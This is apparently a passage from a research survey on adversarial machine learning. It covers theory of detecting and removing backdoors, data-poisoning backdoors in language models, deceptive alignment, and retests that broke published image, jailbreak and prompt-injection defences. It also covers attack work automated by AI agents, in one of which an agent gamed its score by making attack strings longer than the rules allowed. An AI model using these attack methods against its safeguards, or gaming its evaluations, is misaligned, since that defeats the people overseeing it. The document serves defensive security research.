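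1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on at most a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

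The random choice of trigger is what makes defence possible, since an attacker who chose the trigger could hide it too easily.

A defender can check an input for a backdoor by learning several new functions from random samples of the suspect function. The samples almost never include an input that the backdoor changed, so each learned function resembles the original. The defender takes a vote of the learned functions' outputs on that input and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's output. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions.

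Some defences are much faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and ends at a leaf with the answer. Suppose the original and backdoored trees have at most 1,000 leaves each, inputs are random bits, and the backdoor may change the answer on at most one input in 2<sup>60</sup>. Because the backdoor changes so few answers, its trigger must reach a leaf at least 30 questions deep in one of the two trees. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree less than once in a million times. The defender can therefore count the questions asked about an input and raise an alarm if the count reaches 30.

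If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that no efficient test can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. An attacker can use it to hide a circuit's special treatment of one input, even from a defender who has the whole circuit and is looking at that input.

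Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove backdoors without trying to detect them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 38, and has the program compute 7 + 38 = 45, 5 − 38 = 67 (modulo 100), and then 45 + 67 = 12. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

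For a machine-learning model, the defender likewise queries random inputs from the whole population and combines the answers. A backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect any of those queried. Smoothing, by contrast, queries only points close to the input, and a dishonest trainer can corrupt all of those points without noticeably reducing overall accuracy.

Combining the answers works only if the true labels have a suitable structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved their results for labels close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. These assumptions are about the true labels rather than the model, so a dishonest trainer cannot violate them. But nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or the answers of a chatbot have such a structure. When a task is that simple, the client might also be able to train a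 model without help. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models.

### Whether ordinary training could produce such structures

All the backdoors in these proofs need a trainer who deliberately builds them. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs that it is in training and doesn't otherwise. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, but much more likely to produce networks that are hard to understand in a looser sense. A developer with such a network would also have access to the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

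In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (March 2026), Haralambiev hypothesises that ordinary safety training could push a model towards triggers as complex as a cryptographic function, but the accompanying theorem covers only models that already have such triggers.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) argues that computational hardness does not give this advantage to an attacker who uses data poisoning. Such an attacker adds training examples that teach the model to misbehave on inputs satisfying a secret rule. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, it has learned the rule from the examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, training on examples cannot install it. This holds even if the rule depends on a secret key.

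Kaneko tested two such rules on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the first rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the second, the model had to multiply the 16 numbers by secret weights, add the results modulo 1,024, and compare the total with 512. The table gives the range of scores across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing scores 50%.

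| Secret rule | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs | Attacker's model, training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

The models memorised most of the examples for the weighted sum but learned nothing that carried over to new inputs. This rule tests the limits of gradient-based training, but with only 16 numbers it is too small to be a realistic cryptographic problem.

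The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, but obtaining them may be the hard part. In another test, a trigger had to contain all of k secret strings, and the defender had only the model and an existing search tool. For one or two strings, this approach worked as well as having correct labels. For three to eight, it needed about three times as many examples, and for ten it mostly failed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

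Kaneko's proof also does not cover backdoors inserted through the random numbers or by direct changes to the parameters, as in the cryptographic constructions. It starts from a rule that exists before training, so it would not cover a trigger that arose by chance during training. Haralambiev's hypothesis therefore remains open, but there is little evidence that training produces functions this complex.

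### From constructed networks to trained ones

In these proofs, one side has to do a search that the other avoids. A trainer needs parameters that withstand every altered image, while an attacker needs only one image that works. Everyone except the owner of a backdoor key has to search for it. Encryption relies on the same asymmetry, but with the defender holding the key. The advantage need not stay with attackers, and Counter-Attack shifts it by letting the defender move last.

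The proofs also show hardness only for selected networks or tasks. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a certain kind of backdoor trigger is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete, and stressed that this neither implies nor follows from the 2022 results on undetectable backdoors. Wurm's theorem needs no cryptographic assumption, but many networks may still be easy to check. The earlier proofs rule out efficient detection only for particular planted backdoors.

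Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that exact verification stays hard even after adding random noise to every parameter of a network, unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms, so hard networks are not isolated cases. But the noise is added to a network chosen for the proof, and training may never produce a network close to it.

Marro and Lombardi measured the difficulty of attacking small networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, for which they could compute the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. They ran seven standard attacks on each image and kept the closest adversarial example found. On average, its distance was only 2% to 5% greater than the true minimum, although finding the nearest adversarial example is NP-hard.

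## Experiments that retest published defences with stronger attackers

Marro and Lombardi could compare their attacks with the exact answer because their networks were small. Most models in use are too large for this, so researchers have to test a defence by trying to beat it. In a retest, they attack a published defence, usually using its designers' own code. They keep the designers' stated threat model, because an attack that succeeds outside it would not contradict the designers' claim. They give the attacker full knowledge of the defence and more computation than the designers used in their own test, then compare the two results.

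Three large retests, in 2018, 2020 and 2025, covered 34 defences and beat 32 of them at least partly.

### Masked gradients

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues retested the nine image-classifier defences published at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with a claim of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven of them relied on masked gradients, meaning that the gradient an attacker computes is missing or does not lead towards adversarial examples.

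Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Brightness values of 0.52 and 0.521 both become 0.5, so a tiny change to the pixel doesn't affect the output and the gradient is zero. A gradient-based attack then has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged. Adversarial examples still exist, because an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.031 can raise this one to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6.

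To get past a step like this, Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real defence but calculated the gradient as if the rounding had left the image unchanged. The resulting directions are slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Other defences masked the gradient with randomness, so the attackers averaged it over many random draws. A third group of defences passed the image through a long chain of repeated calculations, which made the gradient vanish or explode. The attackers avoided the chain by rewriting the problem using different variables.

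Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven defences with masked gradients, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last. The other two defences both used adversarial training, which trains a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. The better-known of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and the retest did not contradict its designers' claims.

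Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that masked gradients have interfered with a test. One is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more. Others are that a single large step works better than many small ones, and that random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. A designer can check for all of these without inventing a new attack.

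### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly all new image defences came with some test against an adaptive attack, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether the better testing had produced better defences. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each representing a different idea, and their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They contacted the designers before publishing. One group did not answer the first message, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

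These attacks needed no new techniques. Designers had often tested their defences with an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. One defence, for example, tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the image and checking how the classifier's scores changed. Standard attacks produce images on which the classifier is either unusually confident or unusually close to switching to another class, and the designers reported detecting 71% of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The defence detected at most 17% of these, and none after the attackers also took the noise into account.

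More computation could fail without an understanding of the defence. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the image make the network's scores jump. Its designers intended this to make gradients useless. They reported that a version that also used adversarial training had 50.0% accuracy under attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps of a standard attack, which seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. They knew what to compute because they understood the defence, but the successful attack also needed about two million gradient calculations per image, 5,000 times as many as the 400-step attack.

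The two contributions are easier to separate for a defence based on error-correcting codes, which combines many classifiers that each supply one bit of a codeword. Its designers reported 57% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031, and nearly 40% when the limit was 0.5. The second figure should have been a warning, because a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a classifier can then only guess among ten classes.

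The fault was an unnecessary calculation in the code that made the gradient numerically unstable. The attackers removed it and gave the attack a better quantity to maximise, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and counted a success at any point in a run. These 45 runs brought accuracy below 5%. Understanding the code therefore accounted for at least 37 percentage points of the fall, and the repeated runs for fewer than 20.

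### Twelve defences for language models

Gradients are a less reliable guide for attacks on language models, because text consists of separate words and a small change in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues therefore used four kinds of attack:

- gradient-based search, which needs white-box access;
- reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from the scores of its earlier attempts;
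- evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts so far;
- people, in a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Some of the automated attackers had access to a model's internal workings or output probabilities, and others had access to only the text it produced. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case, and the evolutionary search could send up to 800 queries.

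The twelve defences included special prompts, extra training, filters that screen text, and checks that depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks, and in 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore prompt injections, rose from 2% under a fixed attack to 96% under evolutionary search.

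Researchers tested several of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an AI agent reads material that an attacker may have planted. The table gives attack success rates for agents built on two models.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Evolutionary search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
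| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A designer who tested only on that model could have reported a 0% attack success rate for a defence that did nothing.

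The results on GPT-5 Mini are also more mixed than the headline figure of over 90%, since Spotlighting and PIGuard each cut the attack success rate by more than a third. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to overcome this, but they did not test it. The PIGuard filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Participants and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%. Participants did not know whether a defence was running, so these defences could fail even against people without the full knowledge that attackers are assumed to have under Kerckhoffs's principle.

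### What knowledge added and what computation added

The best evidence on this question from the 2025 retest comes from MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice, once normally and once with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags it as caused by planted text. The defence relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run.

Against an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B and defended by MELON, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. Evolutionary search raised this to 76% without any knowledge of MELON, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the normal run. Giving the attacker full knowledge of the method and code raised the rate to 95%. The search added 53 points and knowledge another 19. The same search succeeded every time against the undefended agent, so MELON lowered the success rate by 24 points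 when the attacker didn't know how it worked.

The amount of computation seems to have mattered less. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 of their 800 queries, although independent restarts might have helped.

Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacks do not show how much knowledge of the defence and computing power each contributed. The attacking model received a description of each defence's method and a large number of attempts, and nobody ran it with only one of these. The two contributions also cannot be separated in the attacks on filters, where the search had access to the filter's confidence score.

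*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested an AI attacker against AI agents in 945 contests. The attacker could read each agent's earlier responses before trying again. It succeeded in 0–1% of contests when only the first round counted and in 7.9–16.8% when it had fifteen rounds. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed about 14% of the time, so the two ranges alone do not show how much the attacker gained from reading the responses and how much from having more attempts.

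### A cheaper retest in 2026

The attacks of 2025 required considerable expertise and computation. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a much weaker attacker, using tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark. This attacker does not know which defence is running and sees only whether an injection succeeded. A language model improves the attack over six rounds.

Even this attacker exposed weaknesses in several defences that had looked strong. On an agent built on GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate rose from 0% under the fixed attack to 28.0% against PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against the filter DataFilter. The best earlier automated attack had reached only 5.7% against DataFilter with the same number of trial runs, so the higher rate came from a better search method.

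The filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside material, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. PIGuard let through 54.2% of attacks on such tasks, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. A to-do list is supposed to contain instructions, so an injected instruction does not need to look like it came from an intruder.

Defences that restrict what the agent may do held up better. Progent, which limits the actions available for a given request, let 7.7% of attacks on GPT-4o mini succeed. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from, so planted text cannot trigger a sensitive action, however persuasive it is. This protection requires correctly written rules.

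CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. Several of the researchers who ran this test had also designed ROPE, so an independent retest of ROPE would be useful.

### AI agents that attack defences unaided

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needed its own analysis. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) was the first partial exception. It describes a program that assembles an attack from components of earlier ones. The program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, on 10 of 24 defences, and did about as well or better on the other 14.

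*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defences on their own. Each agent received a defence's code and had to alter images so that the defence's accuracy fell to less than half its normal level. The best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of 51 defences taken from researchers' published code. Another, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of 24 defences that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

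Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed mostly because of software problems. It got 31 of the 51 defences running in the form an attack requires, obtained usable gradients for 22, and completed a one-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11. No model beat any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Masked gradients also caused failures, and when a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never worked out how to fix it. These scores date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to current agents, which program much better.

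A year later, a team at MATS, Imperial College London and two institutes in Tübingen used agents to invent attack algorithms instead of individual attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent such as Claude Code starts with more than 30 published algorithms and their results. It writes a new algorithm, tests it with a fixed amount of computation and studies the result, then repeats the process for about 100 rounds.

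The agents' best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases against the largest version of Meta SecAlign. With the same computation, the best published algorithm succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the agents' success rate was 80%, compared with 48% for the best existing method. The researchers had developed the algorithms used against Meta SecAlign on unrelated models, so the 18-point gain came from a better general method rather than from more computation per attack or from studying that defence. Finding the method took additional computation, and the attacks required white-box access.

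The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the library of published algorithms. They also needed supervision, because one began to game its score after running out of real improvements, for instance by making its attack strings longer than the rules allowed. The researchers still argue that every new defence should have to survive this kind of automated attack before anyone believes its claims. Designers would then no longer need an expert attacker on the team, which would remove one excuse for weak testing.

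### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack disproves a claim of robustness only for the specific model and threat model the claim covers. Tramèr and colleagues accept that some versions of the ideas they attacked may still improve robustness.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. If an attack fails in all 80 randomly chosen test cases, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed in less than 4% of similar cases, but this bound applies only to the attack tested. Attack success against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. The rise was not due to an unlucky sample, and testing the same fixed attack on a million cases would not have predicted it.

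Even a white-box attack can understate how vulnerable a model is. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran two automated attacks on the same small open model. The white-box attack, which used the model's gradients, succeeded in 24.1% of cases, while the black-box attack, which could only send inputs and read outputs, succeeded in 45.2%. By the reasoning of 2018, a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one is a warning sign of masked gradients, but Hofer and colleagues attribute the result to an unstable search at realistic budgets. The black-box attack succeeded only about 5% of the time on GPT-5. That model is clearly harder to attack by this method, but the experiment cannot show how well it would resist a stronger attack.

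Designers can at least report failed attacks carefully. *APEX* (2026) presents a defence for AI agents that held adaptive attacks to a 0% success rate on two benchmarks. Its designers also tried AutoDojo on a third benchmark, where it hardly improved on the original attacks. They did not count that result as evidence of robustness, because an attack barely stronger than the originals is a poor test. The 0% figures still come from attacks they ran on their own defence.

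Confidence in a defence can grow as more people try and fail to break it. Adversarial training is the main example among image defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists it as robust in practice, eight years after the first large retest. The paper also notes that the method is difficult to use with large models, reduces ordinary accuracy, and does not protect against kinds of change that the developer left out of training.

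The 32 successes against 34 defences do not estimate how often defences fail in general. The 2018 retest was closest to a complete sample, but it covered only one conference and left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. In 2020 the researchers picked defences to illustrate different ideas. Nasr and colleagues wanted a range of techniques but skipped CaMeL and similar systems, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted material. Their attack was bound to fail against those systems in most of the chosen scenarios. They added that such defences suit only some tasks, but leaving them out made the overall result look worse for defenders.

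### Whether research rewards attacks too much

Publication habits may also distort the research record. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences among those cited in 16 overviews of AI security, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 among papers from security conferences, while several leading machine-learning conferences had slightly more defence papers than attack papers.

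Zhang attributes the imbalance to different standards of proof. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the system slow or useless. A defence paper may also lose its value if someone later breaks the defence. Companies add to the imbalance by keeping many of their protections private.

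The count is weak evidence because it depends heavily on which overviews exist. One overview of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Attackers are not always well rewarded either. Carlini, Rando and colleagues observe that researchers seldom consider breaking a single image defence publishable, which is why the published retests break eight, ten or thirteen at once.

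Zhang considers the objection that a young field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them. Zhang replies that this is reasonable for new kinds of system, but less so for adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for over a decade. Another objection is that the field needs more work on turning existing defences into usable products, not more papers about them. Zhang partly agrees, and would include engineering and maintenance in the work that deserves more reward.

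The stricter standard for defences is partly unavoidable, because it is harder to show that no attack works than to show that one does. Incentives matter more for retests that fail to break a defence, because these provide useful evidence but are less striking to publish than successful attacks. The literature may therefore understate how often defences hold.

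## Tests of defences built on secret keys and encodings

Few of the defences in those retests had anything like a cipher's key. Other designers have borrowed more directly from cryptography, using a secret key to transform a model's inputs, parameters or training data. Some cite the enormous number of possible keys as a reason to trust the defence.

A large number of keys protects a system only if an attacker has to find the whole key at once. Letter frequencies are enough to break a simple substitution cipher, despite its 26! keys, because a partly correct key already gives partly readable text. Similarly, a lock with ten dials has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a burglar needs at most 100 tries. AES gives no such feedback, because decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit produces the same sort of gibberish as using a completely wrong key.

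### A defence with 10<sup>89</sup> possible permutations

In *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, Duan, Bai and Yang (2026) propose a defence against attackers who tamper with a model's stored parameters. One part of it secretly reorders and rescales each layer's channels (its parallel outputs), then adjusts the neighbouring layers so that the network computes exactly the same function. The key stays inside trusted hardware. A layer with 64 channels has 64! possible orders, which is more than 10<sup>89</sup>, or about 2<sup>296</sup>.

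Duan and colleagues claim only that this step makes the most sensitive parameters harder to find, not that it provides cryptographic secrecy. An attacker may not need the original order. Under their threat model, the attacker has the reordered network with all its parameters, and so can compute gradients and see which channels matter most in their new positions. Rescaling a parameter divides its gradient by the same factor, so multiplying the two cancels the effect of the rescaling.

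In tests of attacks on whole channels, an attack succeeded if the network misclassified an image it had previously got right. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 80–93% of the time. The full defence combines secret reordering and rescaling with error-correcting storage and random noise, and attacks adapted to all these parts succeeded 49–70% of the time. The reordering and rescaling hindered attackers who ignored them. On one network, removing that step raised a standard attack's success rate from 18% to 68%. The full defence is therefore useful, but attackers evidently do not have to guess which of 2<sup>296</sup> orders is in use, because if they did, they would almost never succeed.

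### Classifiers with a secret permutation

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) set out to apply Kerckhoffs's principle to image classifiers. Their system scrambles the pixels of every image with the same secret permutation, the key, during both training and classification. The attacker knows the algorithm, the architecture and the training data, and can see the system's answer to any input, but doesn't know the key. Their test images have 784 pixels, so there are 784! possible keys, or about 10<sup>1930</sup>.

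The tests used two gradient-based attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error, while the fast gradient sign method changes the image in a single step. The table gives error rates, using the ℓ<sub>2</sub> version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Images and attack | Ordinary classifier, unaltered images | Ordinary classifier, attacked | Keyed classifier, unaltered images | Keyed classifier, attacked |
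|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 1.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| MNIST, single step | 1.0% | 92.1% | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 7.5% | 100% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, single step | 8.6% | 60.6% | 11.2% | 27.5% |

Taran and colleagues gave the attacker no key, so they generated adversarial examples against an ordinary classifier and measured how many also fooled the keyed one. Adversarial examples often fail to transfer between two classifiers even when neither has a key. Failure is especially likely with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which stops soon after the first classifier makes a mistake. Taran and colleagues did not test a second, separately trained ordinary classifier, which would have shown how much of the improvement was due to the key.

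The key would make no difference in a fully connected network, where every pixel feeds every unit of the first layer regardless of which pixels are neighbours. Training such a network on scrambled images is equivalent to training it on ordinary images from a different random start. Taran and colleagues used convolutional networks, which process neighbouring pixels together, so their key did affect what the classifier learned.

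The permutation also does poorly on the two tests for a legitimate secret, which are that it is easy to replace and that queries do not reveal it. Changing the key requires training a new classifier. As Taran and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker who sees the scrambled image can easily work out the key, so the system must hide that image inside a protected server or chip. Ten black-and-white images would be enough to recover the key if the attacker numbered the pixels in binary and made each image show one digit of every pixel's number.

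Even if the scrambled image stays hidden, an attacker who can query the system can attack it without the key. If the system returns scores, the attacker can brighten each of the 784 pixels slightly, one at a time, and record how the scores change. This estimates the gradient of the whole system, including the permutation, from 785 queries. A search of 100 steps would take 78,500 queries. Alternatively, the attacker can collect the system's answers on many images, train a substitute model to imitate them, and use the substitute's gradients. Taran and colleagues left attacks that do not use gradients to future work.

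MaungMaung and Kiya, in *Ensemble of Key-Based Models* (2021), reported that keyed defences were not effective enough against attackers who only send queries. They proposed a vote among models with different keys, which means more work for both the attacker and the defender. Later designs extended the approach to larger networks. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) starts from an existing model instead of training each keyed classifier from scratch. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) applies secret keys to the step that turns small squares of an image into numbers for the network. In both designs, the classifier still has to answer queries, and an attacker can still measure how its answers depend on the input.

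### A transformation with no key

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* describes a keyless defence that replaces each pixel value according to a fixed public table. The defence weakened after the attacker retrained for only three passes through the data.

A small test made the defence look more effective than it was. On six selected photographs, seven attacking models gave 16 correct answers out of 42 without the defence and 6 with its mildest setting. On 50,000 images, the same setting lowered the accuracy of an attacking VGG-19 network only from 63.6% to 60.6%, even though the network had not been retrained.

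The defence also reduced the owner's accuracy more than the attacker's. Power consumption depends on how many 1s a pixel value has in binary. The table changes that number by one, but at the strongest setting it changes the pixel's brightness by an average of 88 levels out of 256. The accuracy of the owner's VGG-19 network fell from 72.4% to 2.4%, while the attacker's version, without retraining, scored 52.9%. The researchers suggest that a better defence would need to be random or depend on the input.

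### How InstaHide encodes images

Several hospitals might want to train a model on their combined scans without showing them to one another or to the company that does the training. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed encoding each image so that people could not recognise it but a neural network could still learn from it. The stronger version works as follows:

1. Take two private images and k − 2 random images from a large public collection.
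2. Average all k images using random weights that add up to 1, and mix the labels of the two private images using their weights.
3. Flip the sign of each pixel value in the result at random.

Suppose k = 4, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the four images have the values 0.5, −0.2, 0.8 and −0.6 at some pixel. The weighted average is 0.24, so the encoded pixel is either 0.24 or −0.24. Huang and colleagues call the random choices a one-time key, and the system makes new ones for each pass through the training data.

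The encoding reduces accuracy only slightly. With k = 6, a network trained on encoded CIFAR-10 images scored 89.8%, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training and 72.0% for training with differential privacy.

Huang and colleagues knew that mixing alone was not secure. An attacker can compare the mixture with each public image in turn and identify the ones it contains. Random signs were supposed to prevent this. The attacker would then have to try combinations of public images or guess the signs, and a small colour image has 2<sup>3072</sup> possible sign patterns. With ten million public images and k = 6, there are about 10<sup>28</sup> combinations, or 2<sup>93</sup>. One GPU would need about three billion years to try them all at 10<sup>11</sup> a second.

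They argued that no much faster attack exists by relating the task to the known hard problem of finding which few vectors in a long list add up to a given total. The argument applies to worst-case images, in which the pixels can have any values. They acknowledged that real photographs are not like this and might be easier to recover, but the attacks they tried did not succeed. They also published 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images with k = 6 and challenged others to recover the originals.

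### The attack on InstaHide

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered all 100 images in nearly identical form. Their attack has four steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every pixel. The signs are random and carry no information, so the attacker can ignore them instead of guessing among 2<sup>3072</sup> patterns.
2. Train a neural network to judge whether two encodings contain the same private image. The method is public, so the attacker can make any number of practice examples. The network was right 91% of the time on new pairs.
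3. Compare all pairs of encodings and sort them into 100 overlapping groups, one for each private image.
4. Search for the 100 images that best explain all the encodings. The mixed labels reveal most of the weights.

The attack works without identifying the public images, although the security argument relied on that being difficult. Each private image appears in about 100 encodings, mixed with different public images each time, so the public images behave like random noise and largely cancel out.

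Increasing InstaHide's k was supposed to improve security, with each extra public image multiplying the attacker's work by ten million. Carlini and colleagues found that a larger k instead makes their attack more effective, because an average of many public images looks more like featureless noise. A larger k also reduces the trained model's accuracy.

Once the comparison network was trained, the attack took two GPU-hours and two CPU-hours on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The challenge took under an hour. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, put the total at roughly 12 hours on a P100 (a data-centre GPU), at a rental cost of less than $20.

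A second attack recovered every random sign, because the software chose them with an ordinary random number generator that had only 2<sup>32</sup> possible starting points. Searching these took roughly 100 CPU-hours and cost about $4. A cryptographic generator would fix this flaw but would not stop the main attack.

### The designers' response

Huang and colleagues replied in a discussion of the attack added to their paper. They said that its running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, that it cannot recover an image from a single encoding, and that the challenge had published the encodings themselves. The encodings are intended for federated learning, where participants share only the gradients they compute from their data, so an attacker would first have to recover the encodings from the gradients.

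The point about gradients does limit what the attack showed. The original security argument still fails, however, because it claimed that the images would be safe even if the attacker had every encoding. Without secure encodings, the federated version needs separate evidence that it is safe.

The cubic growth in sorting time gives limited protection. With 10,000 private images instead of 100, sorting the encodings would take a million times as long, or about two million CPU-hours, and comparing all the pairs would take up to 20,000 GPU-hours. At Carlini's prices, the two steps would cost somewhat over $100,000 without any improvement to the method, which is less than half the price of EFF's DES machine. A hospital also cannot increase its number of patients to offset cheaper computing.

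Carlini and colleagues used a separate attack on single encodings. It restored the signs with a neural network, then subtracted the public images that looked most similar to the mixture. With k = 4 and 9,900 known public images, it identified all three mixed-in images in 69% of cases. This setting is weaker than the challenge's. Huang and colleagues had less success with a similar attack at k = 6, where their network corrected only about half of the flipped signs.

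Huang and colleagues also wrote that they had not designed InstaHide to be as strong as RSA, a standard encryption method. Carlini objected that this qualification appeared only after the attack. In December 2020 InstaHide won second place and $50,000 in a competition with 208 entries, according to Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team for method to meld privacy*. The designers told Carlini that the judges had known about the attack. In Princeton University's 2020 slides for the prize, the designers repeated their conjecture about the attacker's workload and noted that the attack "raises some doubts".

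Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that adding data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images, enabled InstaHide to withstand the 2020 attack. They then developed another attack that broke this version too.

### NeuraCrypt

Yala and colleagues proposed NeuraCrypt in 2021 for sharing medical images. Each hospital passes its images through a neural network with secret random parameters and publishes the encoded images with their labels. The network acts as the key and has far too many parameters to guess. Yala and colleagues gave formal definitions of privacy, which InstaHide lacked, and published a challenge that included matching original images with their encodings.

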